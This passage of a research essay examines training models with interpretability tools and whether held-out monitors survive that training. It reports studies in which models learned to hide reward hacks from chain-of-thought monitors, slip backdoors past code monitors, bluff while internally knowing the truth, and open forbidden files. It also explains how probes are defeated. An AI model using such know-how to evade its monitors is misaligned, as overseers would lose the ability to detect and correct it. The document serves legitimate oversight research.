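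Neither the essay nor the interview explains how Goodfire's own algorithms select lessons. McGrath gives commercial reasons for the secrecy, and also wants to be able to back out if the methods turn out to be dangerous. The essay reports that training had not yet got around some of the company's changes to the gradient. Outsiders can't check that claim while the algorithms are secret, but they can look at published methods that Goodfire names as inspirations.

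### Supplying the unwanted trait during training

A toy model shows why it can help to give a model the very trait that a developer wants to avoid. Let $p$ be the strength of the model's pirate activation, which starts at 0, and suppose that pirate texts are easiest to predict when the later layers receive a strength of 3. During training the developer adds a constant $\alpha$ to the activation, and removes it afterwards. The loss is

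$$L=(3-(p+\alpha))^2$$

and training moves $p$ to $3-\alpha$, which is the strength that remains once the constant is gone.

| During training, the developer | $\alpha$ | Pirate strength left in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 3 |
| Adds exactly what the texts call for | 3 | 0 |
| Adds too much | 5 | −2 |
| Subtracts pirate speech | −3 | 6 |

In the second row, the loss is zero from the start, so training doesn't change the weights. Subtracting pirate speech means the model has to learn twice as much of it to compensate, even though subtraction looks like the natural way to discourage it. If the developer holds the activation at zero, the loss stays at 9 and the pressure to reduce it shifts to other layers.

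Preventative steering puts the second row into practice. Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2025 in their work on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe the procedure. A language model writes pairs of opposite instructions, one that brings out the trait and one that suppresses it. The model under study answers the same questions under both, and the persona vector $v$ is the difference between its average activations in the two cases. During fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a new dataset, the developer adds the vector at every token:

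$$h \leftarrow h+\alpha v$$

In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) used the method while teaching Qwen2.5-7B a thousand facts from after its training data ends. This kind of training can also make a model more likely to state things it doesn't know, because true facts that are new to it are much like invented ones. Without steering, training raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but the model also hallucinated more. Subtracting the hallucination vector after training returned hallucination to its original level but cut accuracy to 37%. Adding the vector during training reduced hallucination just as much and left accuracy at 79%.

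They also steered the model while training it on medical data that didn't encourage any bad trait. Sycophancy and hallucination then fell from their ordinary levels to about zero. The toy model predicts something like this when the vector adds more of a trait than the model needs to fit the data.

The last row of the table has some support too. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) cites rates of roughly 20% of answers for GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-4.1. It also describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the misaligned persona. According to the summary in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*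 (2026), this raised broad misalignment from about 24% to about 51%, whereas steering with a random vector of the same length lowered it. The experiment used one training run per condition on a model with 7 billion parameters, so the figures are uncertain, but they suggest that a developer who got the sign of the steering vector wrong would have made the model much more misaligned.

Steering with the correct sign can still fail to prevent the trait. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination. When the data taught hallucination, the trait stayed at 70% or above on every model, even at the strongest steering setting. They steered at a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered at all layers. This may be why the trait persisted, but the training data also differed.

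The same runs had a much larger effect on refusal of harmful requests, which the vector wasn't meant to change. On HarmBench, which measures how often a model complies with such requests, steering against hallucination cut the rate from 72% to 4% on one Qwen model and from 61% to 22% on a Llama model. The vector evidently captures more than hallucination. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened the models' refusals in the first place, so steering may mostly have undone that damage. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects that varied by model and benchmark, and on Llama the HarmBench rate rose from 8% to 12%. General knowledge and coherence held steady, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the changes in refusal.

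In these experiments, the researchers judged the steered models by their answers and did not test whether probes still worked on them. The toy model suggests one way probes could fail. In its third row, pirate strength ends at −2. If that happened for every input, a frozen probe that reads the same direction would give every answer a more innocent score than before and could miss real cases. Refitting the probe should correct this simple shift, but someone would have to check for it.

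### Removing a concept while the model trains

Concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT, takes the opposite approach and deletes the unwanted concept from the activations during training. Casademunt and colleagues, including Nanda, introduced it in 2025. They first fine-tune the model normally and compare its activations before and after, either by finding the few directions in which the activations changed most or by using a sparse autoencoder. A person or a language model reads the texts that activate each direction most strongly and picks out those that represent the unwanted concept. The researchers then fine-tune with these directions removed at a few layers:

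$$h \leftarrow h-QQ^{\top}h$$

The columns of $Q$ are the chosen directions, scaled to length 1 and at right angles to each other. During training, the removal affects both the model's predictions and the gradient, so later layers can't read the concept at that point. The finished model runs without the removal.

Going by the toy model, CAFT should fail, because it holds the activation at zero but leaves the training pressure in place. It probably would fail for pirate speech, since a model can't predict pirate texts well without producing pirate speech. In emergent misalignment, though, a model can fit a dataset of bad medical advice either by becoming malicious in general or by learning to give bad advice only about medicine. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports earlier work in which the general change was easier for gradient descent to reach than the narrow one. If CAFT blocks the general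 change, the narrow one may become the easiest remaining way to fit the data.

Nanda argues that an intervention doesn't need to be as robust when the model has an acceptable alternative. This applies well to CAFT, because breaking it only has to be harder than learning the narrow lesson. Nanda says the CAFT experiments suggest that this works somewhat.

Riché and colleagues compared several methods on nine tasks with five families of models. A method that merely stops a model from generalising looks good if the only aim is to prevent emergent misalignment. The researchers therefore built training data that taught a wanted trait and an unwanted one together, and scored each method on how much of the wanted trait the model kept and how much of the unwanted trait it avoided. In one dataset, for example, the answers were in French and recommended dangerous sports. CAFT did worse on average than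 preventative steering, as one would expect if many of the datasets were more like the pirate texts. However, the margins of error were wide, and the researchers had changed how CAFT finds its directions.

The best results came from Riché and colleagues' own method. They first train a small set of add-on weights, called an adapter, on examples that show only the unwanted trait. They attach it, frozen, while a second adapter learns the task, and then throw the first one away. This works like preventative steering but can supply behaviour too complicated for a single vector. In one test the training answers were in French encoded with a cipher, and the model never saw a plain French word. With the cipher already supplied by the first adapter, the second learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher. (The French was poor, but it improved with more data.)

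*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) comes closest to testing whether interpretability still works after CAFT. It shows that the difference between a model's activations before and after narrow fine-tuning reveals a good deal about the training data. The researchers tried to remove these traces by applying CAFT at the middle layer, which weakened them somewhat but left substantial traces in every model. This is encouraging for auditors, because comparing the model with its earlier version would still reveal what the training had been about. But it doesn't establish whether a deception probe would work, or whether an auditor could still read the concept that CAFT had removed.

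A newer method might do less damage to such tools. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) edits the gradients of the weights instead of the activations, so the model can still represent the concept and use it where it helps. It also finds the direction from the weight update, so nobody has to label the concept. But editing gradients is close to what McGrath expects to fail eventually, so the method would have to keep working over long training runs.

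### Deciding where the model learns something

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the model learn the unwanted behaviour but confine it to a known part of the network. For each labelled example, the developer chooses a mask $m$ of ones and zeros for a layer's activations $a$, and the layer passes on

$$x=m\odot a+(1-m)\odot \text{stop}(a)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and "stop" leaves a value unchanged but blocks its gradient. The layer's output is the same as before, since $x=a$, but the example's gradient flows back through the layer only at activations where the mask is 1.

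In a first test, a small network compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuilt the pictures from them. The researchers routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other 16. They then trained a new decoder on the second half alone, which is much like refitting a probe. It could rebuild the digits 5 to 9 but produced almost the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4, so very little information about those digits had leaked into the second half. Routing can therefore make a network easier to read, because the developer knows where to look.

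Another experiment tested training with a detector that works only some of the time. An agent moved around a grid of 25 squares that contained a diamond and a ghost, and the researchers wanted it to reach the diamond. The training program could identify what the agent had reached only if that square was under oversight, and the agent could see which squares were. When the researchers penalised the agent for reaching ghosts they could identify, it learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and head for nearby ones that weren't. In the routed version, identified diamonds updated one module and identified ghosts updated another. With 5% of squares under oversight, the diamond module alone did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much oversight. The label determined only which module was updated and carried no penalty, so the agent gained nothing by avoiding it.

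Routing also worked for ghosts that nobody had labelled, which Cloud and colleagues explain by an effect they call absorption. Once the ghost module has learned from a few labelled examples, it also contributes to the model's output on similar unlabelled ones, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing. Preventative steering relies on the same principle, but the developer has to supply the vector, whereas in routing the module is learned during training.

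Results with language models were rougher. The researchers routed 20 word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "PCR", to one region of a model with 0.7 billion parameters, then deleted that region. The deletion initially raised the loss slightly more on general text (by 1.94) than on virology (by 1.69). They repaired the model with a little general training, then tried to restore the virology knowledge by training on two relevant documents. The loss remained 0.18 above its original level on virology, compared with 0.03 on general text. In a later version of the method, labelled examples update only a reserved set of weights. Restoring the removed biology knowledge then took seven times as many training steps as with a standard unlearning method.

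Cloud and colleagues suggest that a routed module could also set off an alarm whenever it becomes strongly active. Their main experiments don't test whether independently trained probes or sparse autoencoders still work on a routed language model. The experiments also depend on choosing well which data to route and where, and on the model still behaving sensibly after part of it is removed.

### Where the pressure goes

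Critics of Goodfire's plan think that choosing which lessons a model learns only moves the problem, and one compared the essay to a clever design for a perpetual motion machine. They argue that selection would work if developers could correctly label every component that a gradient touches. Because developers can't, the critics say, the training pressure moves into components that nobody has labelled or fully understood.

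How much this matters depends on how much pressure is left. Suppose fitting pirate texts takes a strength of 3 in a direction the developer has labelled and 1 in a direction nobody has labelled. If the developer blocks the labelled direction, the need for that 3 remains, and training can meet it through any unlabelled component. If the developer supplies the 3 instead, only the 1 is left, which the model learns as it would have anyway. The critics are right that something gets through in both cases, but when the developer supplies the labelled direction, it need be no more than what the labels missed. In Tang and colleagues' hallucination runs, the labels may have missed a lot.

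An experiment by Riché and colleagues supports the view that the method works mainly because the frozen adapter already does what the data would otherwise teach. When they replaced it with a randomly weighted adapter of the same size, the model picked up the unwanted trait as much as it did without an adapter. An adapter for an unrelated trait helped a little, but much less than the one for the unwanted trait.

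The unwanted trait can also remain but show only when a prompt triggers it. After inoculation prompting, models that behave well in ordinary tests can turn malicious when a prompt resembles the training prompt, even if it means the opposite, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant." Riché and colleagues found no new triggers of this kind in three sets of tests on the basic version of their adapters, and an automated auditor searching for more also found none. They call this weak evidence. Versions that kept more of the wanted trait did leave some triggers, though weaker ones than inoculation prompting left.

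For a held-out interpretability test, the kind of problem that remains after training matters as much as the amount. Whatever gets past a method based on a sparse autoencoder is likely to be something the autoencoder represents badly, so an auditor using the same autoencoder would have trouble seeing it. The scan could come out clean even though no penalty had taught the model to hide anything. This is one reason for Goodfire's idea of using different tools for training and testing.

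### Separating beliefs from desires

Byrnes's brain-inspired exception, proposed in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, would let interpretability set the reward as long as beliefs and desires stay apart. People can want something without expecting it and expect something without wanting it, and Byrnes holds that the brain stores the two in different places. In a simplified version, a thought or plan is a list of numbers $b$ on the belief side, and desires are a set of weights $w$ that give it a value:

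$$V=w\cdot b$$

Prediction errors update the system that produces $b$, while rewards update only $w$. A detector can then read $b$ and help set the reward. The argument is the same whether the detector is a linear probe or a team of researchers who stop the system and study it for a week.

If the sales chatbot worked like this, $b$ would include both its knowledge that the car had been in a collision and its plan to deny the collision. When the detector recognised the plan, the penalty would reduce the value that $w$ gives to such plans. The penalty couldn't push the chatbot to represent the collision or the plan in a form that the detector misreads, because only prediction errors change how $b$ represents things.

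Byrnes first wrote that this arrangement creates no gradient that directly undermines the detector. On 13 February 2026, Byrnes added a correction calling this oversimplified, because rewards can still cause a gradual drift towards plans that the detector misses. But the reward can't directly create a hidden plan where the belief side has none, and Byrnes still considers the arrangement much less obviously doomed than the same training on a language model.

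Slower routes also exist, because what a system wants affects what it does, and therefore what it learns. Someone distressed by news of a famine may stop reading about it, and then has fewer beliefs that could cause distress. Byrnes thinks human sympathy is not very robust for reasons like this, and doesn't regard the design as a complete solution or even as certain to be workable.

Current language models lack the separation because the layers that represent the collision also help determine whether the model mentions it. Reinforcement learning normally updates all of these layers according to the reward. When a hidden lie gets a higher reward than an honest answer, the update can change how the model chooses its answer, how it represents the collision, or both.

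A developer could try to impose the separation by freezing the first 20 layers of a model, placing the probe at layer 20 and training only the later layers. The reward could not then change how the model represents any given text at layer 20. But an unchanged copy of the model would produce exactly the same activations for that text, so this approach has the same limits as the copy Goodfire used for its hallucination rewards.

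A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested using gradient routing so that rewards based on interpretability would update only the weights responsible for desires. The commenter also said that a language model may not have such weights, and that creating them might make it less capable. Developers might have to separate these weights from the rest from the start of training, or they might be able to find them in a trained model with interpretability tools. It is also unclear whether routing the reward would stop training from undermining the detector indirectly.

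## Dividing tools between training and testing, and checking the test still works

All these methods try to use interpretability in training without spoiling it as a test. A developer could instead accept that training may spoil some of the tools, and reserve the others for testing.

### Which tools to keep back

In Goodfire's essay, Tom McGrath proposes training with tools that need little computing power and testing with tools that need more. A training tool runs repeatedly and has to improve the model enough to justify the computing power it uses, whereas a test before release runs only once. McGrath would train with sparse autoencoders, transcoders (which imitate a layer's computation with sparse components) and parameter decompositions (which split up a model's weights instead of its activations). He would reserve activation oracles and interpretability agents for testing. An interpretability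 agent is an AI agent that investigates another model by running its own experiments with interpretability tools. McGrath is optimistic about the plan mostly because of how strong he expects these agents to become.

Two tools aren't independent just because one needs more resources than the other, though, and the essay's warning about shared assumptions applies to the most successful tools so far. Roughly, they rely on the assumptions that each concept has its own direction and that a model's activations are the sum of the directions for the concepts present. If training led a model to represent something in another way, all of these tools could fail on it together.

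A toy case shows how a model could represent lying in a way that a linear probe misses. Suppose that two activations have the same sign when the sales chatbot lies, (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and opposite signs when it is honest, (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0) and no straight line separates them, so a linear probe fails even if it is refitted. A sparse autoencoder would probably have no single component for lying either. But the product $a_1a_2$ is 1 for every lie and −1 for every honest statement, so a classifier that can multiply the activations can find the lies.

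Something similar happened in an image model. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, another Goodfire paper, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained a model to tell land birds from water birds on pictures in which the background always matched the bird. They tried several methods to stop the model relying on the background, one of which made the average activations for the two backgrounds equal at a chosen layer. Linear probes for the background then failed at that layer, with an AUROC of 0.44 for the original probe and 0.59 for a refitted one. But a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers. The model had kept the information in a form that linear probes couldn't detect at the chosen layer.

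This is why McGrath wants to use the most expressive tools for testing. An activation oracle is a language model, so in principle it can learn to read patterns that no linear probe can. But it learns from a particular model's activations, and it may not be able to read them after further training has changed them.

### Whether anything lies upstream of the internals

Bronson Schoen objected to training on internals in a comment on Nanda's post, *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Schoen argued that a model's internals produce its chain of thought, which then leads to its answer. A developer who trains on answers can therefore check the chain of thought to see whether an improvement is real, and one who trains on the chain of thought can check the internals. But if the developer trains on the internals and the bad readings stop, there is no earlier stage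 to check, and the obvious possibility is that the internals are now obfuscated.

Nanda replied that this argument depended heavily on the phrase "held out detector". Interpretability includes many techniques, and they need not all break together. If linear probes break, nonlinear ones might still work, and if all probes break, activation oracles might still work. Damage to the probe for one concept may leave the probes for others intact. Nanda compared this with answers and chains of thought, which at first both look like just text that a model writes. Experiments were needed to show that training on one is much more harmful than training on the other. Nanda accepted that all the tools might be fragile, but didn't want people to assume it.

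One way to rescue Schoen's principle would be to reserve a probe in an earlier layer than the one used in training, since early layers feed later ones. Fel and colleagues have evidence that this doesn't work when gradients pass through the training probe. They trained language models against a harmfulness probe at layer 19, and the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, because the gradient travels back through all the earlier layers. Wong, Engels and Nanda instead used a reward penalty, which involved no such gradient, and the drift was concentrated at the layer the penalised probe read. The value of a reserved probe in another layer therefore depends on how the developer trained the model.

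*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, which quotes the exchange at length, adds that a reserved detector could also monitor behavior. If developers train only on internals, an agent's conduct over a long task might still reveal what it is trying to do. This is a sensible extra check, but a model that behaves well whenever it is watched could pass it.

Schoen and Nanda also disagreed about who has to prove what. Schoen expects companies to assume that a useful training method causes no obfuscation until somebody shows that it does, and calls this an inverted burden of proof. Nanda thought this would be easy to show, and would probably give the task to a junior researcher. Nanda thought critics would then also have to show either that the method doesn't work as intended or that the tool it breaks was useful. In either case, somebody has to train a model against one tool and check what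 happens to the others.

### A procedure

A commenter on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposed a compact version of this experiment. Take several methods of detecting misalignment and a benchmark of models with hidden flaws, and train against one of the methods. Then measure how much less the models misbehave, and how much worse the other methods have become at detecting the misbehaviour that remains. A developer who wanted to rely on the result could extend this to seven steps:

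1. List what each tool assumes about the model.
2. Decide which tools to reserve before training starts, and write down what result would count as a failure.
3. Save a version of the model from before any training on internals.
4. Train on one tool, and train a control run in the same way without it.
5. Find or build cases in which the bad behaviour persists.
6. Run every reserved tool on those cases at the same false-positive rate.
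7. Compare the results with those from the control run.

The list of assumptions might start like this:

| Tool | What it assumes | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear probe | The concept keeps its direction and its usual range of scores | A shift or rotation of the activations |
| Refitted linear probe | Some direction separates the labelled examples | A nonlinear code, or bad behaviour of a kind that nobody labelled |
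| Sparse autoencoder | A few known directions add up to the activations | A concept that it rebuilds badly |
| Nonlinear probe | The labelled examples resemble the real cases | Bad behaviour of a kind that nobody labelled |
| Activation oracle | Activations mean what they meant in the model it learned from | Changes in the model since then, or answers guessed from the surrounding text |
| Judge that reads answers | The text contains evidence of the problem | A thought that leaves no trace in the text |

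Two tools with the same entry in the last column are a poor pair to split between training and testing. For instance, a refitted linear probe and a nonlinear probe make different assumptions about geometry but share any blind spot in their labels. An interpretability agent has no row because it inherits the weaknesses of the tools it uses, although it may notice when two of them disagree.

Developers have to decide early which tools to reserve for testing, because a developer with ten tools and a finished model can nearly always find one that gives a clean result. They need to choose the layer, prompt and cutoff in advance for the same reason.

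### Keeping an earlier version

The saved version gives the reserved tools a baseline, and it can later serve as the unchanged copy that reads the new model's text. It is also worth testing because nobody has trained it to satisfy tools that read its internals. Such training therefore can't have made a clean scan of it less reliable. If the scan finds a hidden aim, the later model started out with that aim, and a clean scan of the later model may only mean that training concealed it.

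One forum proposal makes this a strict rule. Developers would trust a model trained on internals no more than the version saved before that training, run the evaluations on the saved version, and do no capabilities training after training on internals. The reasoning is that further training keeps producing new bad behaviour, so repeatedly removing what the tools can detect would let behaviour they can't detect accumulate. Removing bad behaviour only once, at the end, would give any that remains no chance to develop.

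The rule works well for removing a fault that the model already has. It works poorly for reward hacking, which arises during capability training, so a detector meant to prevent it has to run during that training. The saved version then predates the training, so scanning it still supplies the baseline but can't show what the model learned later or replace a test of the finished model.

### Finding cases where the behaviour persists

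If training against a detector succeeds, or seems to, there may be hardly any bad behaviour left on which to test the other tools. Fel and colleagues had this problem in a numbers game where Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The target was in a file that the model had been told not to open, but opening it did not affect the reward. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. With a penalty based on the model's internals, it almost stopped opening the file and solved 96% to 98% of the problems honestly.

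The researchers then checked whether the original probe could still recognise a forbidden file access. Because the trained models now rarely accessed forbidden files, they had the models process transcripts written by the original model. When training had passed gradients through the probe, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on forbidden and permitted actions) fell from 0.98 to 0.57, barely better than guessing. In the other variants it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. A refitted linear probe scored 0.97 or 0.98 in every variant.

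That result supports refitting, and this paper comes closer to the full procedure than any other published work. It trains on one reader and then tests others at five levels, each allowing more to change: the original probe, a refitted linear probe, a refitted nonlinear probe, a probe at another layer, and a separate model. But old transcripts, like the fixed dataset in the Tübingen and Zurich experiment, can't show whether a probe would catch a new way of cheating that the trained model had found for itself. The reserved tools were also mostly probes, so the paper does little to test McGrath's actual proposal, which keeps oracles and agents in reserve.

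*AuditBench* (2026) is better suited to this step. Its makers planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models, then trained the model to keep it secret. An AI investigator tries to identify the behaviour with whichever tools the experimenter provides, from prompting techniques to readings of the model's internals. An automated pipeline also scores how strongly each model shows its planted behaviour, from 0 to 10. After training the models against one tool, an experimenter could use these scores to find the models that still had the behaviour, then test whether the investigator could still identify it with each of the other tools.

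*AuditBench* also found that a tool's effectiveness varies greatly with how the audited model was trained. Ordinary differences between training recipes could therefore hide the effect of training against a tool, so the experimenter should compare each model with its own earlier version rather than with other models in the set.

### What a weaker tool costs

Suppose that a reserved tool flags 80% of bad cases and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. A clean result then comes from 95% of good cases and 20% of bad ones, so it favours "good" by

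$$\frac{1-0.05}{1-0.80}=4.75$$

to 1. A developer who began with even odds would now be 83% confident that the case is good. If training against another tool cuts the reserved tool's recall to 50%, the ratio falls to 0.95/0.50 = 1.9, and the same clean result supports only 66% confidence. The tool still catches half of the bad cases, and might look serviceable. But a developer would need between two and three independent tools of the weakened kind to match the original one.

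The false-positive rate has to stay fixed in this comparison, because any tool can keep its recall up by flagging more of everything. Testers can also wrongly discard a tool that needs only a new cutoff, as *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows with models that no one had trained against a detector.

In one experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters worked on logic puzzles, each with some facts, some rules and a statement that might follow from them. The model could collect a modest reward by claiming, without proof, that the statement followed. It could earn a larger reward by saying that the statement didn't follow, but only if it also correctly listed everything that did. When the second reward was too low, reinforcement learning taught the model to bluff by claiming that practically every statement followed.

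Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a linear probe to the activations at the end of the prompt, and it could tell with 99% accuracy whether a statement really followed. When they applied it unchanged to ten models that had learned to bluff, its accuracy fell to between 51% and 73% (guessing would give about 50%). Yet its AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.99, and a refitted probe was about 98% accurate, so the models still represented the truth while asserting the opposite.

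Both results can hold because, in the bluffing models, the two groups of statements had average scores above the probe's old cutoff but still clearly apart. The cutoff was 0, and a higher score meant "follows". Statements that didn't follow averaged between +2 and +13, while those that did averaged between +22 and +27. The old cutoff therefore missed 55% to 98% of the bluffs.

To reset the cutoff, a developer would raise it until the probe wrongly flagged 5% of the model's true claims. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.92 then gives a recall of about 63%, and an AUROC of 0.99 gives about 95%. Resetting the cutoff requires only true claims from the changed model, which are easier to collect than confirmed bluffs. The developer needs confirmed bluffs only to measure the recall.

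The check may require many bad cases. Distinguishing a recall of 80% from one of 70% by the usual statistical standards takes about 290 bad cases from each of the two models. Cases from one training run also share features that arose by chance in that run, so the developer needs cases from several runs.

### Why a control run matters

The old probe lost accuracy even though the bluffing models were trained without a detector. A developer who had trained them against one would naturally have blamed it for the loss.

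Suppose a reserved tool catches 80% of bad cases before training, 50% after training against another tool, and 60% in a control run. Training against the other tool then accounts for 10 of the 30 percentage points lost, and a developer should use that figure when deciding whether the method is worth using. But to interpret a clean scan of the finished model, the developer must still use the 50% catch rate, whatever caused the fall.

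A control run without a detector may not be a fair comparison. In the puzzle runs that ended honest, the frozen probe kept an accuracy of 91% to 99.6% at its old cutoff, so the damage accompanied learning to bluff, not reinforcement learning in general. Bad behaviour is most likely to develop in a run without a detector, so the control's frozen probes may degrade more than those of the model trained against the detector. The detector would then seem to have protected the probes. Resetting every cutoff before comparing the runs should remove much of this effect, as should comparing runs that ended with similar behaviour.

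Fel and colleagues give an example of what a control can settle. They repeated the experiment in which the Tübingen and Zurich group trained models against harmfulness probes, and added a run with no penalty for harm. The figures are AUROCs on a fixed set of 1,000 answers after 50 updates:

| Training | Original probe | Refitted linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for harm | 0.87 | |
| Probe's score used as a reward | 0.84–0.86 | |
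| Gradients through the probe | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

Compared with the control, the reward lowered the original probe's score by at most 0.03, and the gradients caused nearly all of the serious damage. It made no difference whether the researchers kept the training probe fixed or refitted it after every update. These results come from single runs on each of two models, but the pattern was the same in both.

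One of these runs also bears on Nanda's worry that repeated refitting would eventually leave nothing for a probe to find. After 400 updates with gradients through the probe, about ten times as many as in the original experiment, the original probe's AUROC had fallen to 0.30, so it tended to rate harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. New linear probes still scored between 0.83 and 0.87, and harmfulness was as easy to read from the activations as before. However, the activations had grown so large by then that the training program was leaving some tokens out of the penalty, so the pressure was weaker than 400 updates suggests.

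Damage to a test should be measured by how many bad cases the tool catches, rather than by how far a concept's direction has moved. In the same experiments, the harmfulness direction in one model trained with a reward rotated by about 50 degrees, yet the original probe still scored 0.84.

### Whether the reserved tools work to begin with

A tool that hardly works before training can seem undamaged afterward, because it had little accuracy to lose. Researchers therefore need to test the held-out tools on a problem with known answers, but nobody knows the answers for many of the model's thoughts that matter most.

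One of these is a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Asking a model whether it thinks a conversation is a test changes the conversation, and knowing that a prompt came from a benchmark doesn't reveal whether the model noticed. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built a model that labels its own suspicions. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of AI models that put the sign § in an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to keep using the sign in its answers but stop mentioning the sign or evaluations in its reasoning.

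The model seems to use the sign roughly as intended. On a benchmark of harmful requests, it used the sign in 5% of answers normally and in 94% when its instructions said that it was being evaluated. When the instructions said that it wasn't, the rate fell below 1% on every benchmark tested this way. When the instructions didn't say either way, the model used the sign mostly on prompts that look like exam questions, including nearly all of those in one multiple-choice benchmark. It used the sign much less on prompts with a suspicious purpose.

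Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations that came before it. They tested ten linear probes, activation oracles, and the Jacobian Lens, which estimates the words that an activation disposes the model to say later. They built every tool on the original model, so none had learned what the sign meant. The table gives the best version of each, on the model's activations just before it began to reason:

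| Tool | Median AUROC over four benchmarks | AUROC on the hardest benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian Lens | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Linear probes | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Activation oracles | 0.63 | 0.52 |

None of the tools found the suspicion reliably, and these figures overstate how well they work, because the researchers picked the best version of each tool after seeing the results. If the scores follow bell curves again, an AUROC of 0.72 means the lens detects about 20% of cases at a false-positive rate of 5%. A clean result would then raise a developer's confidence that the suspicion is absent from 50% to only 54%.

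This is discouraging for McGrath's plan, because the activation oracle is one of the resource-intensive tools he would reserve, and it did no better than the tools that need fewer resources. It also did little better than the original model without the oracle's training, which scored 0.58 at best on the same questions. Still, the result covers only one model and one kind of thought, and an agent that could choose its own questions might do better than an oracle with a fixed question. Timing could also partly explain the failure, because the tools had to predict whether the model would use the sign at any later point in its answer, and the model may sometimes have become suspicious only after they had taken their reading. Some of the weakness may also come from the extra training, which changed the model after each tool was built, and a reserved tool would face the same difficulty.

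One of the four benchmarks nearly gave a false success. Its prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.97. One probe scored 0.93 on this benchmark but no better than chance on ordinary conversations. A tool can appear to detect a model's suspicions when it has only picked up the wording of the prompt, so anyone who runs the procedure should also test a simple classifier given only the text. If the classifier does as well as the reserved tool, the tool's score is not evidence that it can detect thoughts the model has kept out of its text.

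## Keeping a reserved signal out of training by accident: lessons from written reasoning

Reserving a tool for testing does no good if its readings reach the training program. The best evidence on how this happens comes from chains of thought. Some leading developers try to keep this written reasoning out of training so that they can read it for signs of misbehaviour, but both Anthropic and Google have trained on it by mistake.

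### The experiment behind the rule

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks while a monitor checked its chain of thought for reward hacks. The model learned to hack without making it obvious in its reasoning. This result led Mowshowitz to argue against ever training on an analysis of a model's thinking.

In Baker and colleagues' experiment, the monitor saw the model's reasoning but not its commands or edits to the code. They left these out on purpose, to study pressure on the reasoning by itself, and acknowledged that showing a monitor everything would be more natural. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises Josh Levy's objection that the model only had to stop writing about its hacks. If the monitor had also seen the code, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than hiding the hack in both places.

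An Anthropic experiment suggests that showing one monitor everything may not be enough. Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to slip backdoors (hidden security holes) into code without detection. The model used its reasoning to persuade the monitor that the backdoor was harmless when the monitor read both the reasoning and the code, and to plan subtler backdoors when the monitor read only the code. When the researchers trained the model against both monitors at once, it could no longer use its reasoning to get more backdoors through.

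So a developer who deliberately trains on reasoning can make concealment harder by choosing the monitors well. When the training is accidental, nobody has made that choice, and the signal that leaks into training may be as one-sided as OpenAI's.

### How reasoning reached the reward at Anthropic

Anthropic (2025) disclosed in a pilot risk report that training had put some pressure on the reasoning text of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. This probably discouraged the models from revealing harmful information in that text. Anthropic had no strict policy against the practice, and its staff had misunderstood one another about it. The misunderstanding was discovered only when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked questions. Anthropic moved away from the practice with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

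Two technical errors followed. One exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 to the training signal in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The other was much larger. Anthropic reported in its risk update for Claude Mythos Preview that the code that computes rewards had access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes, all of which involved operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, or a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had also affected the training of Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

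Anthropic doesn't know how much this changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. It thinks the error may have made the model somewhat better at keeping secrets or at reasoning without writing its thoughts down. The update also mentions a less direct exception to the rule. Anthropic had selected some of the model's training examples from transcripts of earlier models, using filters that had access to the reasoning. This involved no reward, but a filter that drops transcripts with bad reasoning still favours reasoning that looks good.

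Redwood Research estimates that somebody could have caught the 8% error in a few hours by reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received. The arithmetic supports this. If a share $p$ of episodes is exposed, the chance that $n$ random samples include at least one of them is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

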